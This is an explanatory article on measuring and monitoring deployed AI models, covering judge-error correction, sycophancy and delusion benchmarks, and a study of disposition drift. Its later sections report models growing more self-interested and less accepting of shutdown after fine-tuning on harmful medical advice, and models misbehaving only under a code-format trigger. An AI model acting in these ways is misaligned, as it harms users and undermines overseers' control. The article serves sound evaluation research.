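- Doctors do use information that the records lack, but the resulting bias is constant. If the event rate among untreated patients is always 5 points below what it would be for everybody without treatment, a rise of 10 points in one means a rise of 10 points in the other.

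Their monitor is a CUSUM chart whose limits come from a parametric bootstrap. The bootstrap keeps the actual sequence of untreated patients and draws artificial outcomes for them from a fitted model of the event rates, rather than redrawing stored records or regenerating a model's responses. It calculates the chart for many such sequences and sets the limit at each point to keep false alarms to the chosen rate. Since the artificial sequences contain the same patients as the real one, the limits adjust when doctors begin to treat a different group.

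In one set of simulations, the model deteriorated most for patients with the highest predicted risk. The more doctors trusted the model, the longer it took to detect the deterioration. An alternative chart gave extra weight to untreated patients who had been likely to receive treatment. At the highest level of trust, this chart never detected the deterioration, even though it used the true treatment probabilities.

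In an earlier version of the paper, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) found that trust made little difference when low-risk patients were affected just as much. False alarms exceeded the 10% target when the baseline sample was small. In a worst case, the doctors' unrecorded reasons for treatment changed at the same time as the patients' risks. This broke the second condition, and the chance of detection fell by 30%.

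Feng and colleagues also applied the chart to past records from the University of California, San Francisco, for a model that predicts nausea after surgery. They trained the model on data up to May 2019 and began monitoring in December 2019, with a 20% false-alarm rate. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020. They suggest possible causes, including changes in the use of anti-nausea drugs and a different mix of patients during the pandemic.

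A regularly retrained version raised no alarm, although it was monitored only from October 2020. Its AUC, a measure of how well it ranked patients by risk, rose from 0.54 to 0.59, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A model can therefore pass a check of its predicted risks and still be of little use for deciding whom to treat.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, compared six options for a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The treatment is a follow-up appointment. The options combine three measures with two sources of data, and they need different assumptions:

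| Measure | If the hospital assigns appointments at random | If doctors decide |
|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that prove right | Every patient has some chance of either option | The same, plus a record of every factor that affects both treatment and outcome, and a preliminary study of doctors' choices |
| The same share within chosen subgroups | As above | As above |
| Over-confident risk predictions in any subgroup | No further assumption | A record of every factor that affects both treatment and outcome |

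The simulations covered twelve variants of a sudden change after 500 patients, with a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients. Checking for over-confident predictions was consistently the best way to detect the change. A naive method, which ignored the effect of the appointments, was the fastest when the change affected all patients, but only because its figures had already dropped when the model came into use. In other variants it was among the slowest.

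Random assignment helped detection when the change affected patients with an appointment, but slowed it when the change affected patients without one, because doctors left more patients without an appointment than random assignment did. Feng and colleagues consider it reasonable to use the over-confidence check for this model and let doctors make the decisions. This approach doesn't need the preliminary study, but its alarms are harder to interpret and may only show that the model was poorly calibrated from the start.

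The pharmacy chain would have a similar problem if it judged the assistant's warnings by what later happened to customers. A warning that sends someone to a doctor in time may look unnecessary because the harm never occurs. Pharmacists can avoid this by grading the advice itself, based on what the customer told the assistant, but they must then estimate how much harm the advice was likely to prevent or cause.

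## How are tendencies to help or harm turned into numbers?

Grading advice as helpful or harmful requires a written rule, because there is no answer key. Pharmacists can look up the maximum dose of a medicine and mark a stated dose right or wrong, but they may well disagree about whether the assistant should have told a customer with a headache to see a doctor. The harm rate depends on how the rule classifies such cases.

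A propensity also depends on the situations in which it is measured. Suppose one in 1,000 conversations is with a customer in despair, and the assistant mishandles one in ten of these. These failures add only 0.01 percentage points to the harm rate in ordinary traffic, but a test made up only of such conversations would give a harm rate of 10%. Both figures are correct for the situations they cover. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines ability, by contrast, roughly as what a system would usually succeed in doing if it tried.

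*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) illustrates how much the labelling rule matters. The researchers put each of ten models through 225 simulations based on a real security incident. An AI judge sorted the behaviour into five categories, which the researchers then merged into two. By that rule, the models continued attacking in 42% of the runs. This figure includes runs in which a model attempted or merely prepared a harmful action, so counting only completed actions could have given a much lower rate for the same transcripts.

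### Placing a model on a scale

A harm rate changes whenever the mix of situations changes. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose to measure something more stable, a model's position on a scale, and to use it to predict behaviour on new tasks. They start from item response theory, a branch of the statistics of testing, in which the chance of a right answer rises with ability:

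P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a sets how steeply the chance rises. More ability never hurts. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little. If a parent asks for a child's dose without giving the child's weight, an over-cautious assistant refuses to discuss the medicine and an over-confident one guesses. The model therefore gives each question an ideal band, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and multiplies two curves:

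P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

The factor A makes the chance of success reach 100% in the middle of the band, and the slope a increases for narrow bands so that the chance at either limit stays near one half. For a band from −2 to 1 and a basic slope of 1, a model at −0.5 always succeeds, one at 1 succeeds about 55% of the time, and one at 2 succeeds 14% of the time. To find a model's position, θ, the researchers ask it many questions and choose the value that makes its pattern of successes and failures most probable. GPT-4.1 sets the bands using a written rubric with levels from −3 to +3.

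They tested four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. Each had about 250 multiple-choice questions, which were easy so that models would rarely fail for lack of ability. Twelve models answered them with no system prompt and with seven system prompts that each pushed the model towards a level between −3 and +3. The measured level usually followed the prompted level closely, with correlations above 0.9, although one model hardly responded to prompts about extraversion (0.12). Without a system prompt, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion, close to the reckless end. The method can clearly detect a deliberate push, but unintended drift after release would probably be much smaller.

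The researchers then trained a program to predict which of 360 other questions a model would answer correctly. Half had no answer in the accompanying text, so a model that tends to guess should do badly on them. Using only the abilities each question required, the program had an average AUC of 0.67 to 0.69, depending on how the researchers had prompted the models. Adding ratings for ultracrepidarianism raised this by nearly 0.02. On six existing benchmarks, adding propensities raised the AUC by 0.0015 when the program had trained on questions from the same benchmarks, a gain that could easily be chance. The gain was 0.019 when the program predicted results on a benchmark it had not trained on. Ten of the 12 models showed this second gain (p = 0.007), but they all answered the same six benchmarks, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. All these tests measured whether models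 chose the right answer, and none measured harm.

A follow-up paper, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), extends the rubrics to 28 propensities, including the need for power and Machiavellianism. GPT-4o wrote 8,376 questions, each designed to separate two neighbouring levels, and GPT-5.1 rated them without seeing the intended band. Its rating matched the intended band exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. One level is a sizeable error on a seven-level scale. The check covers only the questions and does not yet place any AI system on the new scales.

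A pharmacy chain that samples its own traffic does not need such a scale, because it already measures the harm rate in the situations it cares about. The scale would be more useful before the chain offers its assistant in a new setting, such as a hospital.

### From a definition to a count

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis and colleagues defined eight behaviours, in one line each, for students and an AI judge to count. Four are harmful: sycophancy, escalation of the emotional tone, reinforcement of delusions, and harmful advice. The other four are helpful: pushing back, calming the user, moving to a safer topic, and referring the user to outside help. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user for 20 turns. After every reply, a research assistant marked each instance of a behaviour and rated its strength from 1 to 3. A second research assistant and GPT-5 graded the same replies.

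The judge's prompt repeats the definitions and requires a short verbatim quotation with every instance, so a person can check each label against the words that led to it. The prompt also limits grading to the assistant's replies, since the judge might otherwise count the user's delusions against the chatbot.

The human checks show which definitions work. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on whether a behaviour is present, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

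| Behaviour | Two people | Judge and first person | Judge and second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral to outside help | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Reinforcement of delusions | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Sycophancy | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Harmful advice | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Referrals are easy to recognise, but the graders agreed least on harmful advice, perhaps the category an operator would most want to monitor. This was partly because one grader often labelled a passage as harmful advice when the other labelled it as reinforcement of delusions. Kappa, the measure of agreement, also tends to be low for rare behaviours. The graders agreed better on whether a reply contained anything harmful or helpful at all (kappa 0.50), so the totals are more dependable than the separate categories. Kirgis and colleagues think more training and fewer overlapping definitions would have helped.

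In rating how strong a tendency was, rather than only whether it was present, the judge agreed with each person somewhat more than the two people agreed with each other. That makes it a reasonable substitute for these graders, but the definitions that the judge and graders share could still be wrong. The judge's figures would also vary with the wording of its prompt, which Messing's framework allows for.

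### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Even a good judge can badly misstate how common a rare behaviour is. Suppose the pharmacy chain launches a second assistant, for vitamins and cosmetics, and a judge labels all 240,000 of its conversations in the first month. It flags 1.2% as harmful, the same share that the pharmacists found for the medicines assistant in October. Some of those flags are mistakes, and the judge also misses some harm. Its sensitivity (or recall) is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it flags. Together they determine the flagged rate:

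flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces this correction for a judge's errors to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests. Suppose a judge flags 1.2% of cases as harmful. If its sensitivity is 80% and its false-positive rate is 1%, the true harm rate is 0.2/79, or about 0.25%, and only about one flag in six is correct. If the false-positive rate is 0.5%, the true harm rate is 0.7/79.5, or about 0.9%, which is more than three times as high.

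The chain has to estimate both error rates from a calibration set, which is a set of conversations that both the pharmacists and the judge have labelled. Say it contains 1,000 harmless conversations, of which the judge flagged 10, and 100 harmful ones, of which it flagged 80. Another 1,000 harmless conversations could easily have produced 5 flags or 15. The bootstrap must therefore resample the calibration set as well as the judge's labels:

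1. Redraw the judge's 240,000 labels and calculate the flagged rate.
2. Redraw the 1,000 harmless and the 100 harmful calibration conversations separately, and calculate both error rates again.
3. Apply the correction, and count any negative result as zero.
4. Repeat thousands of times and cut off the extremes as usual.

The 95% interval runs from zero to about 1.0%. If the chain resampled only its 240,000 labels and kept the error rates fixed, the interval would run from 0.20% to 0.31%, which is far narrower than the evidence justifies. In about a quarter of the full resamples, the false-positive rate alone accounts for all the flags. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends reporting how much of the variance comes from calibration. Here that share is more than 99%, so labelling another million conversations with the judge would hardly narrow the interval.

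Lee and colleagues use a formula that accounts for both sources of error and adds pseudo-counts. For the chain, it gives a range of zero to 0.9%. They tested the formula in simulations with 1,000 judged answers, 200 calibration answers, and a judge that recognised 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. Intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time.

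As with prediction-powered inference, the corrected estimate can be less precise than the human labels alone. If a judge correctly labels 95% of each kind of answer, Lee and colleagues' analysis implies that using it gives a more precise estimate than a human audit of the same size only when the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. Most harm rates are far below 6%. If the pharmacists had labelled 1,100 random conversations and found three harmful ones, the Wilson interval would run from 0.1% to 0.8%, slightly narrower than the corrected one. The judge would still be useful for finding harmful conversations to investigate.

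At a harm rate of 0.25%, the pharmacists would have to read about 40,000 random conversations to find 100 harmful ones for calibration, so they need another source. They cannot use the judge's own flags, because the judge's sensitivity would then appear to be 100%. They could use complaints. Lee and colleagues show that their correction stays valid when harm is more common in the calibration set than in the traffic, whereas the standard prediction-powered estimate becomes biased. However, the correction requires the judge to detect harm equally well in both, and harm that leads to a complaint may be easier to spot.

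A new model may need a new calibration set as well as a new audit. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions. The denominator of the correction, the judge's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate, was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's. In one comparison, applying the same error rates to both models made the better one look clearly worse. A small denominator magnifies any error in the numerator, so Fiedler advises reporting the denominator for each model before relying on the correction. On mathematics questions, the same judge's denominators were 0.64 and 0.67, so sharing the calibration would have caused less error.

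*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that, when human labels are scarce, the failure rate and the judge's error rates should be estimated together, with the error rates kept within a range that the labelled data make plausible. This adds a small bias but reduces random variation. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when the researchers also grouped answers by the judge's confidence. These gains are useful, but no method can make up for a calibration set with only a few false positives.

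### Why benefit needs its own measure

An assistant that answered every question with "please ask a pharmacist" would have a harm rate near zero and be almost useless, yet many safety tests could score it as highly as a good assistant. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the 15 August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with an update released on 3 October. The share of replies without disallowed content rose from 27% to 93% in conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and from 51% to 98% in those involving unhealthy emotional reliance. These are large improvements, but a curt refusal could pass such a test as easily as a kind and useful reply. The scores are also a poor guide to ordinary use because the company deliberately chose hard cases, as it explains in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*.

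Measuring benefit, like measuring harm, requires a definition, examples, human checks and a correction for the judge's mistakes. But because benefit is common, different mistakes matter. Suppose a judge marks 61% of conversations beneficial, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The corrected benefit rate is (61 − 10)/(80 − 10), or 73%. With the same 61% marked beneficial, halving the false-positive rate would raise the corrected rate only to 75%, but a sensitivity of 90% would lower it to 64%. So when a harm is rare, measurement should concentrate on false positives, and when a benefit is common, on how often the judge overlooks a helpful answer.

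Deciding who judges what counts as help or harm is harder. A customer may be grateful for a reassuring answer that a pharmacist would call worthless, so the chain could record their ratings separately. Kirgis and colleagues count praise as harmful and a referral to outside help as beneficial, which makes sense for users who may be losing touch with reality, but a customer who asks about sunscreen gains nothing from a referral. The chain should also state what it compares the assistant with, because an answer that repeats the leaflet in the box benefits only someone who would not have read the leaflet.

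Subtracting harm from benefit gives a single net score, but hides how much of each there was. The medicines assistant had 610 beneficial and 12 harmful conversations per 1,000 in October, a net score of 598. An assistant with 700 beneficial and 102 harmful conversations would have the same score. Subtraction also lets good advice to one person cancel out an injury to another, which few operators would defend. Weighting the harms makes explicit how many benefits one harm is judged to outweigh. If a stricter version of the assistant lowered the benefit rate from 61% to 55% and the harm rate from 1.2% to 0.6%, it would be an improvement only if one harm counted for more than ten benefits.

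Kirgis and colleagues report both sides. Their scores add up the strengths of all instances per turn, averaged over 14 conversations and two human graders:

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| All helpful | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Referral to outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

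For people who use ChatGPT itself, the net score improved by about six points from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Nearly all of that improvement came from less harmful behaviour. The rise in helpful behaviour, from 2.39 to 3.22, is smaller than its standard error of about 1.0, so chance could easily explain it.

Averages can hide timing as well. GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to help about equally often in ChatGPT, but GPT-4o did so mostly in the first few turns, while GPT-5 increasingly did so as the conversation went on. GPT-5's pattern is probably safer for a user whose condition worsens. A model can also score well on referrals and still show poor judgement. In one conversation, the simulated user claimed to be in an ambulance and then at the hospital, while still typing, and GPT-5 simply responded positively.

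### The reversal of autumn 2025

Kirgis and colleagues found that this balance of harmful and helpful behaviour reversed in GPT-5 between August and October. In August, GPT-5 scored roughly ten times as high for harmful behaviour as for helpful behaviour on Spiral-Bench, a benchmark by Sam Paech whose method they adapted. By October, it scored higher for helpful behaviour by a similar margin.

Both ratios are based on GPT-5's grades. The human graders also found more helpful than harmful behaviour in October, but by 5.05 to 1.95, a ratio of about 2.6. They did not grade the August conversations in this comparison, so the direction of the change is better established than its size.

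Both tests used the model name gpt-5-chat-latest. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* points out that the provider can connect this name to a new version without changing it. According to OpenAI's documentation, the name refers to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's 3 October update, designed to improve replies to people in distress, is therefore a likely cause of the reversal if the October tests came after it. In that case, the reversal was a deliberate improvement. Anyone still relying on the August result in October would nevertheless have been wrong about the model, and researchers who trusted the name could just as easily have missed a change in the opposite direction.

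### What users report

Scoring a chatbot's replies cannot show how it affects people's lives, and outside researchers rarely see the conversations. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) instead used 137,154 public posts by 89,346 users of the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, dating from December 2022 to November 2025. A program found 128 recurring features in the posts without being told what to look for. The researchers removed features that were too vague or off the subject, then had GPT-4.1-mini label every post for the remaining ones.

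They then looked for points when a topic's frequency began to rise or fall faster. They bootstrapped the posts 100 times and kept a turning point only if it appeared in at least half of the resamples. Posts about using ChatGPT as a therapist and posts about feeling attached to it both became steadily more common after a turning point at the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The bootstrap shows that this result does not depend on a few unusual posts, but it does not establish that GPT-4o was the cause. They also considered only the dates of twelve major releases as possible turning points, so a change a few weeks earlier or later would probably have been assigned to one of those dates.

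Many of the users felt they had benefited. Of the posts about therapy but not companionship, 20% also told a personal story of positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Among all such stories, the share about mental health rose from 14% before GPT-4o to 41% afterwards, while the share about productivity stayed at 23%. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users posted many complaints on the forum. Dai and colleagues classified 1,332 posts from about a week as complaints about GPT-5, and at least 406 of them involved emotional support or attachment. Some of these users missed warmth and praise that Kirgis and colleagues' rubric might well count as sycophancy. A monitor based on users' opinions could have recorded the change as a loss, although one based on the rubric recorded an improvement.

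Dai and colleagues also tested whether anyone could have noticed the trend in time. Their monitoring method, PuLSE, applies sequential tests to the daily posts and raises an alarm when a topic becomes more than 5% more common than before. With a 10% limit on false alarms, it would have raised one for therapy on 29 October 2024, before GPT-4o's behaviour became a public issue in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that flattered users excessively. But the researchers chose to track therapy knowing that it had become important. The result also depended on how the program had learned to recognise the topic, and PuLSE would have raised no alarm using the features found by March 2023.

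None of these figures measures how often harm or benefit occurs. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and people post about what is new to them or moves them strongly. According to an industry report that Dai and colleagues cite, companionship and social or emotional issues account for only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, far below their share of the complaints about GPT-5. Dai and colleagues take the gap as a sign of how much this use matters to people, but it may equally mean that people who lose a companion are more likely to post than people who lose help with spreadsheets. An operator can use such posts to decide which harms and benefits to define next, then estimate how common they are from a random sample of conversations.

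## How small a change in a model's disposition can repeated tests detect?

A random sample of conversations reveals little about behaviour that users rarely prompt. Customers hardly ever ask the pharmacy assistant whether it would accept being switched off, so an operator who wants to know has to ask. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, calls a model's stable tendencies its disposition. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, published in October 2026, he worked out how small a change in disposition a set of questions can detect, then changed two models to see whether the questions would detect the changes.

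The questions cover three dispositions. For self-interest, they offer the model more resources, access or independence than its task needs, and a reply counts as aligned only if the model declines. For acceptance of oversight, they ask whether the model would let its operator stop or modify it, and conditional acceptance does not count. Each of these sets has 30 questions in six wordings. The remaining set consists of 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, in one wording each, and the aligned reply is a refusal. Kaplan compares two versions of a model as follows:

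1. Have both versions answer every wording twice. For self-interest, this gives 360 replies per version.
2. Have a judge label each reply aligned or not aligned.
3. For each wording, subtract the old version's mark from the new version's, and average the differences. The result is the drift in percentage points.
4. Redraw the 30 questions with replacement 10,000 times, keeping all the replies to a question together, to get a 95% interval.

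Step 1 regenerates responses, while step 4 resamples records.

### Comparing a model with itself

Because each version answers everything twice, the operator can compare its first set of replies with its second. This is a null test, meaning the true difference is zero. It works even with a biased judge. The two sets are interchangeable, so a harsh or lenient judge will treat both alike on average, as Kaplan (2026) explained in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, an earlier study of ways to make models cheaper to run.

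In the drift study, Kaplan ran the null test on 40 combinations of model version and setting. For self-interest, the 95% interval excluded zero in two combinations, the number expected by chance. It excluded zero in one combination for oversight and in none for harmful requests. The two sets in each test still typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest, so an operator who compared single runs without an interval would often report a change in an unchanged model.

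A judge that labelled every reply aligned would also pass the null test. A monitor therefore also needs a positive control, a change known to be real. In the earlier study, Kaplan included two settings with known losses of quality. Both losses appeared in the judge's scores in the right order, but they were about twice as large as expected, partly because the new test contained harder problems.

Neither check would reveal that a judge's error rates differ between the two versions, as they did between the models in Fiedler's biology questions. A null test on a single server would also miss differences between servers. In the drift study, Kaplan's results for one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points from server to server.

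### The minimum detectable change

In a two-sided test at the 5% level, an estimate counts as a change if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true change is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate will fall short about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true change must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because a normally distributed estimate falls further than that below the true value only 20% of the time. So

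minimum detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

For a 90% chance of detecting the change, the factor is about 3.2. Halving the minimum detectable change requires four times as many questions, as does halving the width of an interval.

Kaplan tested Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no such reasoning phase. The minimum detectable changes, in percentage points, were:

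| Model and setting | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5 to 3.2 | 5.2 to 5.7 | 11.1 to 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5 to 8.0 | 8.6 to 8.7 | 21.7 to 23.3 |
| Llama | 8.3 to 10.8 | 7.6 to 11.3 | 19.6 to 20.5 |

Qwen with reasoning gives the aligned answer to about 95% of the self-interest questions, so its replies vary little and the standard error is small. Llama gives the aligned answer only about 63% of the time. Detecting a drift of 5 points in Llama, or in Qwen without reasoning, would take 50 to 140 questions instead of 30. Small changes are hardest to detect on the harmful requests because there are only 35 of them, without paraphrases.

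A more consistent judge would hardly help detect smaller changes. When the judge labelled 600 replies a second time, 98.5% of the labels stayed the same, and its inconsistency accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the self-interest comparisons. Most of the rest came from the models' randomness. These figures exclude disagreement between different judges, which Messing found to be a large source of variance in absolute scores.

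The operator can reduce the models' randomness by asking more questions or by collecting more answers to each one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that covers both. (Miller calls the repeated answers resampling, but they are regenerated responses.) For n questions and K answers to each from versions A and B,

minimum detectable change = 2.8 × √[(ω² + σ²(A)/K + σ²(B)/K) / n]

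Here ω² measures how much the true change varies from question to question, and σ² measures how much one version's answers to the same question vary. In Miller's example with 198 questions, raising K from 1 to 10 lowers the minimum detectable change from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Even unlimited answers per question would not bring it below about 6.6, because ω² does not shrink with K.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that answers to the same question usually varied more than results did between questions, so repeated answers are often worth collecting. In Kaplan's data, the benefit of repeated answers depends on the comparison. The design effect was 3 in a comparison with large drift, which implies that unlimited further answers to the same 30 questions would narrow the interval by only about 15%. In another comparison, with almost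 no drift, answers to the same question showed no sign of correlation, and more answers would have helped about as much as more questions.

Rare behaviour takes far larger samples. Suppose a study reports that a model's rate of misaligned replies rose from 0.4% to 0.9%. The variance of a single yes-or-no label is p(1 − p), which is about 0.0040 at the lower rate and 0.0089 at the higher. To detect the difference of 0.005 with 80% probability, the study needs

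n = 2.8² × (0.0040 + 0.0089) / 0.005² ≈ 4,000

independent replies from each version. That many replies would contain about 16 misaligned ones before the change and 36 after it. With a design effect of 3, the study would need 12,000. Replies to a handful of questions cannot meet this requirement, however many there are, and one widely used test of misalignment has only eight questions.

With 1,000 labelled conversations a month, by the same formula, the pharmacy chain could reliably detect a rise in the harm rate from 1.2% only if the new rate were about 3% or higher. To detect a rise to 1.9%, it would have to label nearly 4,900 conversations a month.

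### How large a change could go unnoticed?

A non-significant result, such as the rise in the pharmacy assistant's harm rate from October to November, does not show that nothing changed. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends testing whether the change is smaller than a limit that the researcher sets in advance. This takes two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a fall larger than the limit and one to rule out a rise larger than the limit. Both therefore succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within the limits.

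Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, which is how far a range centred on zero must extend in each direction to contain the 90% interval. For the pharmacy chain, the 90% interval for the change in the harm rate runs from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 1.6 points, so the equivalence bound is 1.6 points.

Lakens suggests that researchers with no other basis for a limit set it at the smallest effect their study has enough power to detect. That would be a poor rule for a safety monitor, because an operator with a smaller sample would get a looser limit. The limit should depend on how much additional harm the operator is prepared to accept.

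### Training on harmful medical advice

To create a known drift, Kaplan fine-tuned both models (trained them further) on 6,000 medical questions, each paired with either a correct answer or a subtly harmful one, and varied the share of harmful answers. Kaplan compared each resulting model with the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers. This matters because harmless training can change a model too. With reasoning off, Qwen's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points after training on correct answers.

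The table shows the fall in the aligned rate for self-interest, in percentage points, and the share of harmful answers to 240 medical questions that were not in the training set:

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in self-interest score, Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Fall in self-interest score, Qwen, reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
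| Fall in self-interest score, Llama | – | – | 18.6 | 26.5 | 30.6 |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

Training on harmful medical advice therefore made the models more self-interested, although the training set was unrelated to self-interest. Researchers call this spread from a narrow topic emergent misalignment. With reasoning on, a training set that was three-quarters harmful had no detectable effect, with an equivalence bound of 2.9 points. With reasoning off, the same model was aligned 30 points less often, so an operator who tested only with reasoning on would have passed the model.

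The drift was also uneven across dispositions. In a preliminary run on seven of them, Qwen's overall score fell by only 2.6 points, with an interval from a fall of 8.2 to a rise of 2.4, while its self-interest score fell by about 18. A disposition chosen for its large change will tend to show a smaller one on retesting, so Kaplan then wrote new self-interest questions, and on these the score fell by 12 points. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could likewise differ widely in what they did wrong.

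The result with reasoning on may depend partly on how Kaplan handled unfinished replies. After fine-tuning, Qwen often reached its limit of 8,000 tokens (word fragments) before giving an answer. Even the version trained on correct advice did so at least once on 30% of the questions. Kaplan discarded these attempts and asked again. In a separate experiment, Kaplan cut the reasoning off after 4,096 tokens and made the model answer. A drift of about 4 points remained at the 75% share.

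### Why might reasoning hide the drift?

Deliberate concealment, in which the model reasons its way to a selfish choice and then gives an innocent answer, is an unlikely explanation. Kaplan had the judge label the last part of the reasoning separately, and at the 75% share, only 6 of 349 replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. However, nobody had checked how well the judge labels reasoning.

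A ceiling explains part of the effect, because reasoning makes every version of Qwen more aligned, including the reference version, and percentages change less near the top of the scale. With reasoning off, harmful training at the 75% share cut the odds of an aligned answer about fivefold, from 7.2 to 1 to 1.3 to 1. I estimate roughly that the same cut with reasoning on would have lowered the aligned rate from 96.6% to about 84%. Kaplan measured a fall of about 1 point, so the ceiling cannot explain the whole effect.

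One possible explanation is that the model learned to behave differently mainly when it answers directly, because its training examples contained no reasoning. Kaplan tested this indirectly by replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, such as repeated dots. At the 75% share, the drift was 23 points with no reasoning, 15 with filler and 5 with 256 tokens of the model's own reasoning. The effect of filler is uncertain because results with filler differed clearly from those with no reasoning in only one of four comparisons.

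Evidence from another kind of training suggests that learned misbehaviour can depend on format. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt told it to format its answers like code.

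Kaplan also suggests that reasoning may restore the influence of the model's original safety training. The model's own reasoning did hide more drift than filler did, but studies of other models give little reason to expect this effect in general. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found that the internal states of four open models at the first token of reasoning largely predicted whether they would refuse a request. Switching reasoning on changed a model's usual decision for at most 30% of prompts, and none of the four became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

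Reasoning can also make a model less safe. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on in four sizes of Qwen3, an older model family, and the share of unsafe answers rose by 1.7 to 9.1 points. The rise was clear in all but the largest of the four. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports an increase from 4.5% to 30.2% on HarmBench for the larger Qwen3-32B. These experiments do not contradict Kaplan's result, because they used harmful requests and models without the medical fine-tuning. They do show that an operator cannot assume either setting is safer.

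The training format seems the best supported of these explanations for the drift that the ceiling does not account for. Kaplan proposes testing this directly by fine-tuning on harmful answers that include reasoning and checking whether the drift still disappears when reasoning is on.

### Readings from inside the model

An operator with access to a model's internal activations can also check them for drift. Kaplan used a method that Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. It covers seven traits, such as power-seeking. For each one, they give the original model five instructions that encourage the trait and five that oppose it, each with 30 questions. The difference between the average activations under the encouraging and opposing instructions defines a direction for that trait. They then run 115 neutral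 prompts through the fine-tuned model and measure how far its average activations have moved in that direction.

On training data not used for calibration, Nghiem and colleagues' monitors missed 1.8% of the checkpoints (saved stages of training) at which a model was dangerously misaligned, and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the others. In Kaplan's experiment, the power-seeking reading at the 75% share had moved 71% of the way to its value at 100%, as had self-interest with reasoning off. The readings come from the prompt, before any reasoning begins, so they indicate what the training changed but cannot predict what the model will say after reasoning.

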